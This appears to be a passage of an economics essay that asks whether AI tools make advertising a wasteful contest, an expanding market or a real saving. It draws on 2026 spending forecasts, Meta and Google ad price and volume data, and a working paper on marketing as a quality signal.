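Budgets here include staff, agencies and software as well as advertising space. Because inflation and population growth raise both budgets and sales, an "unchanged" budget is one that stays the same as a share of sales.

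Average market share can't distinguish between the three explanations. The shares of all the sellers in a market add up to 100%, so the average seller gains no share under any of the three.

A contest is harder to recognise in two cases. Where a platform sells a fixed number of slots, advertisers bid up the price of each slot instead of running more advertisements. A contest can also raise budgets if AI brings in new rivals or makes the outcome depend more on who puts in the most effort, and spending figures alone cannot distinguish this from market expansion.

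### Advertising is growing faster than the economy

WPP Media, which buys advertising space for large companies, publishes one of the most widely used advertising forecasts. It now expects world advertising revenue, excluding US political advertising, to grow by 11% in 2026, to about $1.3 trillion, according to Business Quarter's *Global advertising growth forecast rises to 11%* (2026). Its forecast for 2026 was 7.1% in December 2025 and 8.9% in June 2026. It expects growth of 8.5% in 2027.

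Advertising accounts for a little over 1% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) describes this as the highest share since 1999, above the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000.

Narrow estimates put US advertising at about $420 billion in 2025, or 1.4% of US output. MediaPost's *Winterberry '26 U.S. Ad/Marketing Forecast* also counts spending on other marketing and data. By that measure, US spending was $607 billion in 2025, about 2% of output, and should reach $664 billion in 2026.

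WPP Media's *2026 Global Midyear Forecast* (2026) puts US advertising growth at 11.9%, or 13.9% with political advertising. The extra two points probably reflect the midterm elections more than AI. Forecasts that Digiday reported implied US output growth of 4 to 5% in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. Those forecasts assumed inflation of about 2.8%, and it had reached 4.2% by May, so output in dollars may have grown faster than expected, though advertising very likely still outgrew it.

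Other forecasters agree on the direction but define advertising differently. *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026* (Rijo, 2026) gives the research firm's world total as $1.34 trillion. WPP Media's world total is slightly lower, but its social media figure, $453.9 billion, is 15% higher than WARC's. In June, the consultancy Madison & Wall expected growth of 8.3%, to $1.42 trillion, according to EMARKETER's *Global ad spending ticks up as AI drives growth* (2026). By December, Madison & Wall was also forecasting 11%, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026).

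Advertising's share of the economy should stay constant if marketing is a pure contest in which effort has become cheaper, and should fall or stay level if the saving is real. The share has risen, so neither account explains total spending on its own. But several causes other than AI tools could have raised it.

Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026) reports that advertising grew at about the same rate as output for decades, until the COVID-19 pandemic. Brands then spent more to justify higher prices to consumers, and many still do. This change began before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI can't have started it. Other factors Axios mentions are better measurement of digital advertising, the millions of small firms that now advertise, and Chinese companies looking for customers abroad.

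Some of these newcomers may owe their start to AI, which Axios says makes it easier for startups and foreign firms to enter new markets. In the contest model, extra rivals raise total spending and leave each firm with less. They could also give buyers better or cheaper products, but the spending totals would not show whether they did.

AI companies are large advertisers. WPP Media attributes part of the growth in advertising spending to them and part to older companies that use AI to become more efficient. When an AI company buys television time to promote its chatbot, it adds to total spending, but the money doesn't come from savings on marketing.

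WPP Media's figures imply that most of the roughly $130 billion increase in advertising spending in 2026 goes to social media (about $80 billion) and search (about $27 billion). WPP Media expects advertising inside AI search to bring in $9.8 billion in 2026, less than 1% of the total, and more than $120 billion by 2030. The Media Leader reports that much of this growth comes from budgets for ordinary search, so not all of the $120 billion would be extra spending.

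### More advertisements at higher prices

The platforms report the number of advertisements separately from their price. Google's figures come from the quarterly filing of its parent company, Alphabet, as reported in Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Meta's come from its 2025 results, its first-quarter and second-quarter releases (both 2026) and EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). All figures are changes from a year earlier.

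| | Volume | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, all of 2025 | Advertisements shown +12% | +9% |
| Meta, first quarter of 2026 | Advertisements shown +19% | +12% |
| Meta, second quarter of 2026 | Advertisements shown +14% | +12% |
| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | Advertisements shown +10% | +14% |
| Google's own sites, third quarter of 2026 | Clicks +8% | +4% per click |
| Google's partner sites, third quarter of 2026 | Advertisements shown −14% | +14% |

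Meta showed 10% more advertisements and their average price rose by 14%, so advertisers spent about a quarter more. If they had kept their budgets for Meta constant, the price would have fallen by about 9%. Some of the extra money may have come from television or newspaper budgets. WARC expects television advertising to grow by only 1.2% in 2026 and publishers' advertising to shrink by 2.4%.

Users are also seeing more advertisements. The number of daily users of Meta's apps grew by only 4% in the year to March and 3% in the year to June, so advertisements per daily user rose by about 14% in the first quarter and 11% in the second. AI recommendations that keep people on the apps longer would cause some of this increase even if the number of advertisements per minute stayed the same.

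Advertisements can become more expensive without raising the advertising cost of each sale. Suppose 1,000 advertisements cost $10 and bring in two sales, so the advertiser spends $5 per sale. If the price rises by 14% and better targeting also raises sales by 14%, each sale still costs $5 in advertising. The advertiser would be willing to pay the higher price whether the additional buyers were new to the market or came from a competitor.

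Average prices can also change when the mix of advertisements changes. Suppose a company sells 90 advertisements at $1 and ten at $5, for an average of $1.40. If it stops selling 20 of the $1 advertisements, the average rises to $1.50, although nobody pays more than before. Something similar may have happened on Google's partner sites, where advertising in mobile apps grew while advertising on websites shrank. Revenue there fell by about 2%, with fewer advertisements at higher prices. If anyone could place cheap AI-written advertisements on these sites, there would be more advertisements at lower prices.

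Both companies say AI is helping. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said its AI investments were driving growth in searches, which grew at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But paid clicks grew 8% in that quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, so more searches don't translate directly into more advertising. Mark Zuckerberg said in Meta's third-quarter release (2026) that "our investments are paying off". Neither remark separates the effect of tools that write or target advertisements from that of better recommendations, new advertisers or a growing economy.

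The share of advertisers' spending that society loses depends partly on what the platforms do with the money. In the third quarter, Meta's revenue was $13.4 billion higher than a year earlier but its costs were $20.9 billion higher, so its operating profit fell by 37%. That would fit the idea that competition to be the platform uses up the platform's profit. But Meta's costs also pay for AI products that may earn money later, and Alphabet's operating profit rose by 30% in the same quarter, helped by its cloud business.

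### What the totals leave out

Advertising totals record what platforms, broadcasters and publishers receive. They mostly leave out spending on copywriters, designers and marketing staff, where AI writing tools should save the most money.

Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on advertising space and $150,000 on making its advertisements. AI cuts the production bill by a fifth, or $30,000. If the firm keeps the $30,000, its total costs fall and its spending on space doesn't change. If it buys more space instead, its spending on space rises by 3%, although its marketing budget hasn't changed. Spending on advertising space can therefore rise in a pure contest even when no firm has increased its marketing budget.

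If every firm did this, the recycled savings would explain only three of the 11 percentage points of growth in 2026. They could explain most of the growth only if production cost much more than in this example, or if AI saved a much larger share of that cost in one year.

Surveys of marketers can cover the part of the budget that media totals miss, if the questions include it. *Media budgets feel the heat for third year in a row* (More About Advertising, 2026) describes a survey from the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body whose members buy advertising rather than sell AI tools. In the survey, fewer global marketers than before expect their media budgets to grow in 2027.

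This can be consistent with WPP Media's forecast of 8.5% growth, because the federation represents mainly large multinationals, while much of the growth may come from small firms, exporters and AI companies. Tighter budgets at large companies don't show that AI has saved them money, since managers also cut budgets when sales are weak.

A useful survey would ask marketers for their total marketing budget before and after adopting AI, the number of advertisements they ran and where any savings went. Marketers can report these more reliably than whether their advertisements got better, because most don't see their rivals' results. Asking only whether AI saved them money would not show whether the savings went to more marketing. A marketing director who saved $30,000 on copywriting could truthfully say yes whether the money was spent on Instagram or returned to the finance department.

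### A model of US marketing since the 1990s

*Marketing, Market Power, and Welfare* (2025), a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, estimates what an earlier improvement in marketing technology cost the economy. It starts from two US trends since the mid-1990s. Firms have spent more heavily on marketing, and those that spend the most on it relative to production have increasingly been firms with high markups. A markup is the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit. A kettle that costs $20 to make and sells for $30 has a markup of 50%.

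In the model, buyers can't observe a product's quality, so firms signal it through marketing, which can raise spending. As a simplified example, suppose the maker of a bad kettle would earn $20,000 if buyers believed the kettle was good, while the maker of a good one would earn $60,000 because its customers come back. A campaign that costs slightly more than $20,000 then proves that the kettle is good, since the maker of a bad one would lose money by copying it.

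Now a new technology lets a campaign reach more people, so the maker of a bad kettle would earn $28,000 by passing it off as good. The maker of the good kettle therefore has to spend more than $28,000 to prove that its kettle is good. Each buyer learns no more than before, although the campaign may inform more buyers.

*Marketing, Market Power, and Welfare* finds that a 40% increase in the scalability of marketing technology accounts for both trends. Scalability is roughly how easily a firm can expand its marketing, so an increase is more like the wasteful fall in γ in Frankel and Kartik's formula than like a uniform cut in costs.

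The estimated welfare loss is about 1.7% of steady-state consumption, which is what people consume each year once the economy has fully adjusted. That is about $1,000 a year for a household that spends $60,000. Across the United States it would be around $360 billion a year, close to the narrow advertising total. Extra advertising probably accounts for only part of this loss, because in the model hidden quality and uneven markups also discourage new firms and lower productivity.

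The 40% comes from calibration, which means it was chosen to make the model reproduce the two trends, not measured directly. Matching both trends is more demanding than matching only the rise in marketing, which could have many causes. But if something else produced the trends, the calibration would wrongly attribute them to marketing technology. For example, software costs little to copy and is often heavily marketed, so a shift towards software in the economy might produce both trends without any change in how marketing works.

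The size of the loss also depends on the assumption that marketing acts as a signal. If much of it instead helped people find products they would otherwise have missed, the same rise in spending could have left them better off.

The paper's example of a more scalable technology is the internet, not generative AI. AI may well have made marketing more scalable again, but applying the 1.7% loss a second time would not show its effect, because the loss depends on how buyers judge quality and which firms gain most from the technology, and AI could change both.

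The working paper's proposed remedies include support for new firms and subsidies that depend on a firm's size. New firms help in its economy because they bring new products. In the Tullock model they compete for the same prize, so another entrant only adds to the spending. An AI tool that mainly helped unknown firms could therefore offset some of the loss in the working paper's model but add to the waste in the Tullock model.

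### Figures that would separate the explanations

The same rise in advertising spending can accompany very different results. Suppose the firms in one market together spend $100 million on advertising space and $20 million on production and staff, and sell 10 million units. After they adopt AI, their spending on space rises by 10%. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| | Before AI | Pure contest | Market expansion | Genuine saving |
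|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising space | $100 million | $110 million | $110 million | $110 million |
| Production and staff | $20 million | $10 million | $18 million | $5 million |
| Total marketing budget | $120 million | $120 million | $128 million | $115 million |
| Units sold by all firms | 10 million | 10 million | 10.8 million | 10 million |

WPP Media's totals correspond to the top row, which is the same after AI in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would need each firm's full marketing costs and the number of units all its rivals sold. Revenue is a poor substitute for units because it also rises when firms charge more.

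The researcher would also need to know what would have happened without AI. Sales might have grown by 8% anyway, or fallen. The researcher could compare markets where firms adopted AI early with similar markets where they adopted it late. This would help most if the timing depended on something unrelated to sales, such as when a platform made a tool available in each country.

Even if unit sales clearly rose, buyers might not be better off. They may have bought less of something else, as Pigou suspected of people who acquired a taste for currants, or they may have regretted the purchase. Returns and repeat purchases would help detect regret, and sales in related markets would show some of what buyers gave up.

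Amazon already has much of this information, because it sells advertising to competing brands and records what they sell on its site. But it doesn't know what those brands pay their copywriters, or whether someone who bought a kettle on Amazon would otherwise have bought one in a shop.
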